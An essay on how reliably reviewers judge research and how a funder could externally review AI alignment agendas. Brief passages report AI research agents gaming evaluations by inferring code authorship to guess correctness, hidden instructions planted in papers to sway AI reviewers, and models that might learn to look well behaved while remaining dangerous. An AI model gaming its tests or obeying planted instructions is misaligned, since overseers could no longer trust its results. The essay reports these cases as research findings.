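The evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, whose work van der Most reviews, suggested that evaluations do change decisions when the findings are uncontroversial and call for only small changes, or when a programme is in crisis and nobody knows what to do. Edinburgh in 1971 and the Human Brain Project in 2014 both fit her description of a crisis. A review of a field in less trouble will probably have less effect.

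Hindsight also distorts the sample of reviews. Many people see ALPAC and Lighthill as mistakes because machine translation and AI later succeeded, partly thanks to continued support from other funders and countries. A review that persuaded every funder to abandon a promising field would probably not be famous.

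## What experiments show about choosing reviewers

Funders ordered most of these reviews only once, so it is hard to tell how much each verdict depended on the choice of reviewers. Researchers studying ordinary peer review can test this directly by giving the same grant proposal or paper to different people and comparing their judgements.

### Two panels judging the same work

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported an experiment in which new reviewers assessed 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The proposals included 25 funded and 25 rejected ones from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics). The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, while tossing a coin would have reversed half. One critic complained that the article left out so much that readers had to guess at parts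 of the analysis.

In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Stephen Cole later attributed the reviewers' disagreement to a lack of consensus at the research frontier of every discipline, not to bias. If he was right, choosing reviewers more carefully would not make them agree much more.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice run a larger test of the same kind. In 2014 its organisers divided their reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they divided the senior members by hand to give each committee the expertise it needed. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports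 that the committees disagreed on 23.0%.

Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because both committees rejected most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7% of papers would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%, of them. The real committees' disagreement rate was only about a third lower. If the disagreements were evenly divided, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

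### What an agreement coefficient means

Studies of grant review usually measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who read them. If it is 1, all the reviewers of an application give it the same score. If it is 0, two scores for the same application are no closer, on average, than scores for two different applications, so the funder can't use one reviewer's score to predict another's.

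In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found an agreement coefficient of zero among 43 reviewers who scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). However, all 25 applicants eventually won funding, some after revising their applications, so the sample contained no hopeless cases.

The coefficient is lower when applications are similar in quality, even if the reviewers are no worse. Suppose the variance in scores due to the applications is 1 and the variance due to the reviewers is 3. The coefficient is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If a researcher keeps only the best applications, the variance due to the applications might fall to 0.1, and the coefficient drops to 0.1/3.1, or about 0.03. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low coefficients had used a restricted range, such as the top 18% of applications. Pier's result therefore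 shows that reviewers could not rank good applications, but they may still have been able to tell good applications from bad ones.

The largest recent study covers the full range. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found coefficients of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. Averaging several reviews helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has a coefficient of r, the average of k independent reviews has a coefficient of

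kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When r is 0.2, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and twelve give 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach that threshold. The funders used three to five on average.

Specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although the Norwegian team had expected them to agree more. The funders had not assigned reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder cases. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better on what to fund. Two specialists may disagree because each has noticed a real fault that the other missed, so their disagreement does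 not show that they are worse judges.

### Rejecting the worst and choosing the best

Reviewers agree more easily on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In the same study of expertise, pairs of reviewers agreed about 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because two reviewers can differ over how bad an application is and still both reject it.

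Seven years after the first NeurIPS experiment, its organisers found that accepted papers' review scores did not correlate with their citation counts. Among rejected papers, most of which had come out elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations.

The evidence from the NIH seems more favourable to reviewers. *Does peer review choose the best science?* followed more than 130,000 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, after allowing for the applicant's record. But a reanalysis, described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, found that this depended on the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the best 20%, the more successful of two grants had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The NIH's funding cutoff usually falls within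 this range, between the top 10% and the top 20%.

Nobody can fully test how well review scores predict results, because a funder does not see what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the NIH has particular reasons for choosing the few grants it funds despite worse scores, and that it asks applicants to fix the faults reviewers found. Both practices would make the scores look less informative than they were.

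### Reviewers close to the subject

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition and assigned proposals to reviewers at random. A US medical school invited short proposals on endocrine disease. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some from unrelated fields, and gave each 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

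In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and using only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think experts notice more faults. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

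Very novel proposals also did badly, though a little novelty helped. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse bets on average. They also had no measure of how good the proposals were, so they could not determine whether the experts' harsher judgments were right.

Danielle Li found a bias in the opposite direction when she studied almost 100,000 NIH applications in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH committees have long-serving members and temporary ones with less influence, so she compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of long-serving ones. Each additional long-serving member who had cited the applicant raised the chance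 of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. She quotes one reviewer's attitude to applicants from other specialities: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

The same reviewers were also better at recognising good work in their own area. To measure quality, Li used citations to papers that closely matched the application but came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, which allowed her to include rejected applicants. She estimated that ignoring these connections would have lowered the quality of NIH research by 2–3%, because the lost expertise would have outweighed the gain in impartiality. In the more cautious version she published four years later, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Citations are also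 an imperfect measure of quality, since fashionable areas attract more of them.

The two studies can be reconciled because their reviewers worked under different conditions. Boudreau's reviewers read anonymous proposals, and most had little to gain from the result. NIH committee members knew who was applying, and a grant to someone in their own area could help their own work. Reviewers of a whole field are in much the same position as the NIH committee members, because everyone knows whose work is at stake.

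Reviewers also influence one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could change their scores after seeing other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. Lam had recalled committees rallying around the first definite opinion, and these experiments suggest that they may do so more readily when that opinion is negative.

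### Utts and Hyman on psychic research

In 1995 a US government review deliberately paired two reviewers with opposing views. Since the 1970s, intelligence agencies had funded research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe places and objects one cannot see. UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence* puts the cost of the basic research at $20 million over 20 years. Congress then directed the CIA to take over and review the programme, called Star Gate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE [Controlled Remote Viewing]*. The CIA's *Statement of Work* (1995) called for a panel of outside experts to judge the programme's usefulness and scientific validity.

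The CIA hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a private nonprofit, to run the review. AIR chose the two main reviewers to represent both sides, according to its draft report, *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995). Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had published favourable articles on psychic research and knew the programme at first hand. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a leading sceptic. AIR considered both fair-minded. It also added two of its own specialists in research methods, who had no background in the subject.

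The panel was not perfectly balanced. Hyman had served on a National Research Council committee that in 1988 found little or no support for remote viewing. David Goslin, AIR's president, had directed that review and also coordinated this one.

Utts and Hyman answered the same four questions in separate reports, read each other's work and discussed by telephone why they disagreed. AIR printed both reports and a reply by Utts, and gave its own opinion on the points the two could not settle. Edwin May, the programme's lead scientist, had told the panel which studies he thought were strongest, so it could not easily overlook them.

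In a typical experiment, a viewer described a hidden photograph and a judge ranked five photographs by how well they matched the description. By chance, the right photograph should come first a fifth of the time. The reviewers agreed that the ten most recent experiments had produced too many matches for chance to explain and had avoided the best-known flaws of earlier work.

Utts and Hyman disagreed about the cause of the results. Utts thought they established psychic ability by the standards of any other science, saw "little benefit" in more experiments designed to prove it, and wanted to study how it worked. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, could not point to any obvious flaw but replied that unusual results can have many causes, and that the programme's secrecy had denied other laboratories the chance to expose any hidden errors. He added that each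 generation of psychic researchers had offered proof it considered conclusive, which the next generation then discarded. Utts answered that researchers had needed 22,000 men to show that aspirin reduces heart attacks, and that sceptics had never run an experiment large enough to detect such a small effect.

Even so, both reviewers wanted independent judges to match the existing descriptions to the photographs again, which would have been cheap. The original judge had usually been May himself, who knew the viewers' habits well. AIR agreed with Hyman that nobody had shown the cause to be psychic, and with Utts that an effect can deserve study even if it appears only under some conditions.

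The programme ended instead because its reports weren't useful for intelligence work. AIR's staff interviewed seven representatives of agencies that had used the viewers, and concluded that the reports were vague and that nobody had ever used one to guide an operation. May himself estimated that about 20% of a viewer's information was accurate, with no way to tell which 20%. AIR therefore advised against using remote viewing for intelligence, whether or not it was real.

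Hyman considered interviews with users poor evidence, because people readily see a match between a detailed description and whatever they believe the target to be. He suggested misleading the judges about the target half of the time. But the tendency to see matches would have made users too generous, so their low opinion of the reports is more convincing.

Pairing opponents reduced a long quarrel to a disagreement about causes and a test that both sides accepted, though it did not produce a consensus. Lighthill, an outsider working alone, had nobody to do this with. But the method depends on finding opponents like these two. Hyman called Utts's report perhaps the best defence of psychic research he had seen, and many scientific opponents would not have been so gracious.

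### Lotteries and AI reviewers

If reviewers cannot rank the applications near the cut-off, a funder can draw lots among them. In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject the weak applications and sometimes choose the very best for funding, and the rest enter a draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation adopted random selection as a tie-breaker in 2021. In 2022, the British Academy began a trial that selected at random from all the small-grant applications that met its standard.

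Lotteries are fair and save reviewers from inventing distinctions. They also provide the random comparison that Lindner and Nakamura lacked, because winners and losers differ only by luck. A funder that follows both groups can find out what its money achieved. But it cannot use a lottery to decide whether the whole subject deserves money. It would also need many more than a handful of research agendas to learn much from the comparison.

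The Norwegian figures imply a need for more reviewers, and AI systems could supply them. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford compared comments from the model GPT-4 with those of human reviewers on papers from the *Nature* family of journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points matched those of a given human reviewer, compared with about 29% between two human reviewers. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but human reviewers agree with each other so little that matching their rate of agreement is a low standard.

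In 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, in which an AI system privately sent reviewers suggestions on some 20,000 reviews, for example where a comment was too vague. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. The trial aimed to make reviews more useful to authors, and it does not show that AI can choose better research.

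Applicants may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. Averaging ten reviews from one model also reduces error much less than averaging ten from different people, because the averaging formula assumes independent errors and copies of a model tend to make the same ones. Funders of alignment research have another reason for caution, because the reviewer would be the kind of system the research is meant to keep under control.

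### From single grants to whole fields

None of these experiments tested reviews of whole fields. The closest equivalent to the NeurIPS experiment for a field was unplanned and took place in Britain in 1972, when the research council's computing committee, Lighthill and Sutherland all assessed AI within a few months. Lighthill expected its central research to fail, while the other two wanted more money for it. Three opinions are too few to show how often reviewers of a field disagree, but they do show that a funder could have received the opposite advice by asking someone else.

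Chance does more harm in a review of a whole field than in a review of individual grants. If a funder that awards hundreds of grants gets a quarter of them wrong, many good projects will still receive money. A field review leads to a single decision, and researchers who lose their funding may have nowhere else to apply.

Adding reviewers helps less than the formula suggests if they share an assumption. Twelve people who all expect AI to develop gradually may give an alignment agenda very similar scores and all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement would then make the verdict look more reliable than it was.

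The finding that reviewers are better at recognising poor work than at identifying the best probably applies to AI alignment agendas too, since it fits the record of the field reviews.

Li's results apply only partly to reviews of a whole field. Specialists' knowledge would help a funder judge whether the field's results are sound, as it helped the NIH. But the NIH had already decided to fund biomedical research, so favouritism between areas did it little harm. A field review has to decide whether the area deserves money, so specialists' preference for their own area could do far more damage. This is a good reason to combine peer review with the relevance review that the National Academies described, although almost all alignment experts have a stake in some agenda.

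Of these studies, only the Utts and Hyman review judged a whole programme, and it is a single case. The CIA could also ask whether anyone had used what the programme produced. Alignment lacks that test, so reviewers of most alignment agendas would have to settle more of the scientific argument before a funder could decide.

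## How to design an external review of alignment agendas

There is no ready-made procedure for reviewing a whole alignment agenda, but funders could borrow from two recent sources. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code for judging individual research claims, with a scoring guide for funders and journals. The new Alignment Journal has published its criteria for accepting papers. Neither covers whole agendas, so funders would have to draw the rest of the procedure from past reviews.

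The review would cost about $120,000. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. Six reviewers doing the same would cost $90,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The Alignment Journal expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, so a close check of ten central papers would add $30,000. The total is less than a tenth of one per cent of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, but almost a quarter of what MIRI received in 2016. A review on this scale makes sense for funding requests of many millions of dollars, but smaller grants can do without one.

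### Terms of reference

The terms of reference should require two separate verdicts, one on the agenda's scientific merit and one on its likely benefits. ALPAC judged practical research by early savings, which left no place for work that would take longer to become useful.

A funder who adopts an existing standard for alignment research has largely decided which agendas will win, even if the standard suits its original purpose. The Alignment Journal seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and it plans to decline, without review, papers on unprincipled training techniques evaluated mainly by performance. A laboratory that compares every method with a simple baseline would tend to pass over theorems instead.

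Reviewers disagree about how AI will develop, so they should estimate an agenda's payoff twice, once assuming that current methods for alignment and control keep working and once assuming that they fail. The funder can then weight the two estimates by its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director in 2026, guesses in *Returning to ARC* that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC's research is meant for that case. A reviewer who put the chance at 5% would value the research about a fifth as much as one who accepted Christiano's guess, without finding any fault in it.

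Navaie adds a sensible rule that claims should require more evidence when their intended use is more consequential. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list what they don't know and declare their interests. Researchers who claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk need an independent replication or a hostile test. The rule would stop a panel from demanding proof of safety from researchers working on a two-year-old theory.

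The review's terms should also allow the panel to recommend anything, including closure, an option the Human Brain Project's mediators could not consider. The funder should publish the terms before the panel starts, so that nobody can add private guidance of the kind Lighthill received.

Separate verdicts on scientific soundness and likely benefit leave the funder with a harder decision than a single verdict would. But the scientific verdict is useful even to a philanthropist who cares only about reducing risk, because unsound work is unlikely to help under any view of the future. Judgements of benefit are the least reliable part of any review, so it helps that the funder can use the scientific verdict to rule out some agendas before anyone has to argue about superintelligence.

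### Near and distant reviewers

ALPAC never heard from Georgetown, neural network researchers ran much of DARPA's study, and four advisers with rival ideas judged the relevance of MIRI's work. A mixed panel would reduce all of these problems. Of six reviewers, two might know the agenda's methods without working for the group under review, and two might come from neighbouring fields such as statistics or control engineering. The fifth could work for a company that would have to use the results, and the sixth could hold a view of AI's future opposite to the group's.

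All six reviewers should declare their funding, friendships and competing projects. Navaie would also have them declare any privileged access to models, data or computing power that an outsider checking the work would lack. Each reviewer should score the agenda alone before the panel meets, since experiments suggest that reviewers lower their scores after seeing more critical ones. The panel should then report the scores of near and distant reviewers separately, so the funder can see whether only insiders rate the work highly.

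The Alignment Journal already has this mix of editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, who developed part of MIRI's old agenda, and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. A member of its advisory board can also serve as an ombudsman who hears complaints against editors, and a funder could copy this arrangement. But the journal's advisers include Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both help lead organisations with their own agendas.

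That overlap is the main difficulty with any panel in this field. Declaring an interest does not remove it, and there may not be two well-informed people without one. Paying reviewers might attract more outside candidates, although the journal notes that some government researchers, including most at the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot accept payment. Outside reviewers also need longer to learn the subject, so the estimate above allows 100 hours each.

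### Asking what would count against the agenda

Before weighing the evidence, the panel should ask the agenda's proponents which results would make them abandon it or scale it back. Supporters of cold fusion explained away failed experiments, and people argued about whether HARPY had passed its test, because nobody had settled in advance what would count as failure.

Supporters of two theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers to agree in advance on the predictions, the pass marks and what each result would mean (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Workspace theory holds that an experience becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal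 cortex playing a large part. It predicted a burst of activity there when an image disappeared, which the teams mostly did not find. Integrated information theory places consciousness in a network towards the back of the brain. It predicted lasting synchrony within that network, and the teams did not find that either.

Both theories survived the test. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that theorists could change their claims about brain regions and keep the mathematical core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Alignment researchers could respond to failed predictions in the same ways. Still, outsiders now know that two predictions failed after both camps had accepted them as fair tests, and the cold fusion reviewers never had comparable evidence.

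Authors may also choose tests they are sure to pass. A funder can guard against this by letting a rival group comment on the list before it is final, which would add perhaps a few weeks of negotiation. Some authors will have no answer, and the panel should record that too. David Reinstein has built an early prototype that collects "what would change my mind" statements from online forums, so a panel could start with the authors' existing public statements.

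### Evidence and baselines

Reviewers for NSERC's *Alliance Society* grants in Canada must judge solely from the application and may not ask anyone else's opinion. That rule is fair to competing applicants but would be a poor one for reviewing a field. ALPAC could have learned about the satisfied scientists at Oak Ridge only by asking around. An alignment panel should visit the group it is reviewing, interview the group's critics and former members, and choose for itself which results to examine.

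The panel should also commission at least one independent replication, because it probably won't find one in the literature. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external attack on the central claim in any of them. The sample is small and one person classified all the papers, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check is only 28%. For experiments on large models, replication is the most expensive part of the procedure, and the group may have to lend the panel computing power.

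When an agenda produces a method, the panel should compare it with the simplest existing alternative, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. The alternative should get the same data and a similar amount of tuning. Otherwise the comparison can mislead, as the unequal tank test in DARPA's study did.

Many theoretical agendas have no such alternative, and the panel should say so without counting it as a failure. It can instead ask what the theory lets people do that they could not do before. UK AISI suggests possible products in its description of learning theory, including early indicators of failure, impossibility proofs and new algorithms. The panel can also compare the agenda's current state with its state two years earlier and with what its researchers expected at the time to achieve.

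This gives theorists an easier test, as critics will point out, and the remedy is to limit how much funding they can win by passing it. An agenda without a baseline might receive enough to keep a small team working, but a large expansion would have to wait until the agenda had produced something outsiders can measure.

### The verdict and its publication

The panel should report how sound the work is, how it has done on the authors' own tests, what it would be worth in each of the two futures, and how much money it should get. Lighthill gave no costed advice, so committees could read his report as a simple no. The panel should recommend stopping an agenda completely only if the central work is unsound or has failed a test that its authors accepted. Other agendas that it rejects should keep a fraction of their funding until a second review, because reviewers are better at spotting poor work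 than at ranking the rest, and many of these rejections will be close calls.

Dissent and the authors' reply should appear with the verdict, on the first page. Few people read as far as the replies to Lighthill or page 34 of ALPAC's report. The Alignment Journal's "reviewer abstract" is a good format to copy. For each paper the journal accepts, a reviewer will write one to three public paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organisers tried this on a set of conference papers and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers.

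The journal lets authors withdraw a paper if they dislike the abstract, and then nothing appears. This rule would not suit a funder, because if a group under review had that power, only favourable reviews would be published.

Publication might make reviewers less candid, especially junior ones who may later need a job from the people they criticise. The journal plans to keep discussions confidential and, by default, name the reviewers of accepted papers afterwards. A funder could publish the names and interests of the whole panel but keep individual drafts private. Publication can also hurt the reviewed group's fundraising, as MIRI's staff suspected, so the group should have about a month to reply before anyone else sees the report.

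### A date for the second look

The original decision should include a date for the next review. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up to ALPAC's comparison or to Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI.

A scheduled review might come too late if AI advances suddenly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a national or international AI project set metrics for how hard alignment is proving, and reassess its chances as capabilities grow. A funder could likewise bring the review forward if a new kind of system appears or an agenda fails one of its tests.

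To illustrate what the second look can achieve, suppose that three of ten agendas would succeed, and that the reviewers keep 80% of those and cut 70% of the others. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured the accuracy of field reviews.

| | Good agendas | Poor agendas | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under review | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| First panel keeps | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| First panel cuts | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
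| Second panel restores | 0.48 | 1.47 | 1.95 |

More than half of the agendas the first panel keeps are good, compared with three in ten at the start. Funding the other 5.5 at one-fifth of their budgets costs 1.1 full budgets a year. A second, equally accurate and independent panel then restores 0.48 of the 0.6 good agendas among them, along with 1.47 poor ones.

Recovering good agendas this way is expensive because only a quarter of the restored agendas are good. Suppose the second look comes after two years, and any agenda needs five years of full funding to show its worth. The reduced funding costs 2.2 annual budgets and the restored agendas cost another 9.75, which works out to about 25 annual budgets for each good agenda recovered. The first panel's choices cost about nine for each good agenda, but refusing to cut anything would have cost about 46 for each good agenda the first panel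 missed. A second look is worthwhile if a successful agenda is worth more than 25 annual budgets, which is plausible for research that might prevent a catastrophe.

Better evidence improves this trade-off. If two years of new results allowed the second panel to recognise 90% of the good agendas and reject 85% of the poor ones, it would restore 0.54 good agendas and only about 0.74 poor ones.

All of this works only if the second panel is independent of the first. If it repeats the first panel's mistakes, it will restore no good agendas, and the reduced funding will have achieved nothing. The second panel should therefore have new members, some of whom reject the first panel's main assumption. All of them should record their scores before reading the earlier verdict.

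Reduced funding also harms the researchers. A group of ten would shrink to two, and the best people might leave, as Michie said they did after the Lighthill report. A fifth may be too little for agendas that need expensive computing, so the fraction should depend on what a skeleton team needs.

### A measurable agenda

Chen and colleagues' work is about as testable as alignment research gets. They set AI agents to cure small language models of ten known failures, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents tried to improve several benchmark scores at once and never saw a further benchmark that the team held back. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

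(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, would score 0.5. The team combined the scores by geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved got zero overall. Agents had to describe each method before seeing its result and could not revise that description afterwards.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

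A panel could check most of this in weeks because the code is public. The panel would probably object to the human baseline. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, but they never saw any results and could not improve on their first idea. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let a few researchers revise their methods over several days.

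The panel would also note that two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Anthropic, and that Anthropic's models both did the research and checked it for cheating. The researchers might accept a failure on new benchmarks written by outsiders, or on much larger models, as evidence against the agenda.

Reviewers would judge the work's payoff very differently in the two futures. Cheap fixes for known failures are clearly useful if current methods keep working. But if those methods break down because systems learn to look well behaved, a model could pass every benchmark and still be dangerous. It would be reasonable to fund the work fully and have outsiders run a new test each year, without convening a full panel every time.

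### A theoretical agenda

ARC wants to predict how a neural network will behave from its internal calculations, without relying on samples of its behaviour, because sampling can miss rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one in a million inputs, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

ARC's agenda was once much harder to test. ARC used to ask how to make a model report what it "knows" when its output doesn't reveal that knowledge. For example, a model might "know" that a burglar has tampered with a camera but predict only that the footage will look normal. A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the question made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

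ARC has since found a baseline, random sampling. Its researchers conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of calculation can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling does. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that already beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, so outsiders are already testing part of the agenda.

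Trained networks are the next step, and they are much harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. The same researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag". This is nearly the answer a panel needs, and the panel would only have to agree with ARC on a date and on what counts as a good example.

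Other parts of the plan are too vague to test. ARC calls its preferred kind of estimate "mechanistic" but has no clear definition of the word. It also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture. The panel should list these parts as not yet possible to judge and leave them out of the score.

Statisticians and physicists could assess the algorithms without any opinion on AI risk, but no panel could check Christiano's estimate that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. However, he also calls the project a falsifiable bet, and sees a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months. A funder could limit its potential loss by paying for one year instead of five, specifying the test on trained networks now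 and reviewing the result at the end of the year.

### Whether there is time for a review

Many people in the field expect very capable AI soon. The founders of Sequent, a new alignment nonprofit, wrote that superintelligence "may be developed in the next few years" and that alignment might not be ready, according to Import AI (2026). On that view, spending a year on review panels would waste time needed for alignment research.

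A review does not have to delay the research. The funder can pay for the first few months immediately and make the larger commitment depend on the verdict. Lighthill surveyed a whole field in two months, and a panel of six could examine one agenda in three months. The second review can come after six months if the funder expects rapid progress.

Haste is also dangerous in this field because funders can miss a weakness that many agendas share. Christiano warns that many current approaches depend on shaping how a model generalises from its training, and that their chances of success are highly correlated. If capable models learn to please their trainers whatever the details of training, all of these approaches fail. A funder who approves grants one at a time may never notice this, whereas a panel comparing several agendas would be looking for it.

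The objection is strongest when it concerns the reviewers' time, since reviewing ten agendas would take about 6,000 hours of expert work, or more than three working years for one person. Anyone who thinks only a year or two remain should review just the two or three largest agendas.

### Scarce researchers

A lenient review keeps talented people on research that will fail. If each agenda in the worked example employs ten people, the first panel's cuts would free 44 of 55 people for other work and leave 11 in place. The second panel then calls for about 20 people, about 15 of whom would join agendas that will fail.

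This is a good argument for making the reduced teams small and stopping them from hiring until the second look, but a weaker one for closing them. People do not move freely between agendas, and a mathematician who loses a post in alignment theory may go back to pure mathematics instead of testing language models. Closing a group also loses much of its unpublished knowledge, which makes a mistaken closure hard to reverse.

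### Findings that cannot be published

Some alignment results might help people build dangerous systems or get past safeguards. MIRI kept most of its later research private for a similar reason, but outsiders cannot check private research. Hyman made the same complaint about research on remote viewing.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers could publish everything, publish with redactions, show the sensitive parts to vetted outsiders, or announce a result now and release it later. A committee including at least one independent reviewer would approve each restriction. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and when it would reconsider the restriction. A public log would list the type of material withheld, the date for reconsidering, and the names of the people who signed the decision. Anyone could appeal to a new committee,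 at least half of whose members had no part in the first.

A funder could make this a condition of its grants. MIRI could still have left its results unpublished, but vetted reviewers could have read them and the public would have known when to expect another decision. The weakness is that vetted outsiders would be scarce and would come from the same small group as everyone else. The lead researcher also sits on Navaie's committee, but a funder would do better to have that person give evidence without a vote.

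Nobody has shown that the code improves research. In a trial of the scoring guide on eight papers, the scorers' agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That shows people can apply the guide consistently, which is a necessary first step.

### Tests run by AI systems

AI agents may soon make it cheaper to try an agenda than to have a panel debate it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people may one day have to do with systems more capable than themselves. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on earlier methods and recovered 23%. The agents took five days and cost about $18,000, much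 less than a review panel would.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect their own implementation. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In one task they worked out which AI model had written each piece of code and used that to guess whether it was correct. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents are not good enough at locating such tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations, which means deciding what would count as success. A review panel makes the same decision when it agrees on tests with the researchers who proposed an agenda.

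AI systems can also forecast the results of experiments before anyone runs them. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank proposed changes to AI systems by how much each would help. Without records of earlier experiments, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. With records from the same kind of experiment, it rose to 0.77. Records mattered more than which model was used or how much it reasoned. However, these experiments measured performance and speed, not alignment, and a new theoretical agenda has few comparable records.

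A funder should therefore use AI agents to rerun experiments and attack results, which would remove much of the cost of replication. For measurable agendas, agents could eventually do most of the panel's work. They are much less useful for judging whether success on today's models is evidence that an agenda will work on stronger ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists choosing between research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly. If an AI system recommended which agendas to fund, the funder would therefore still need people who could judge its reasons.
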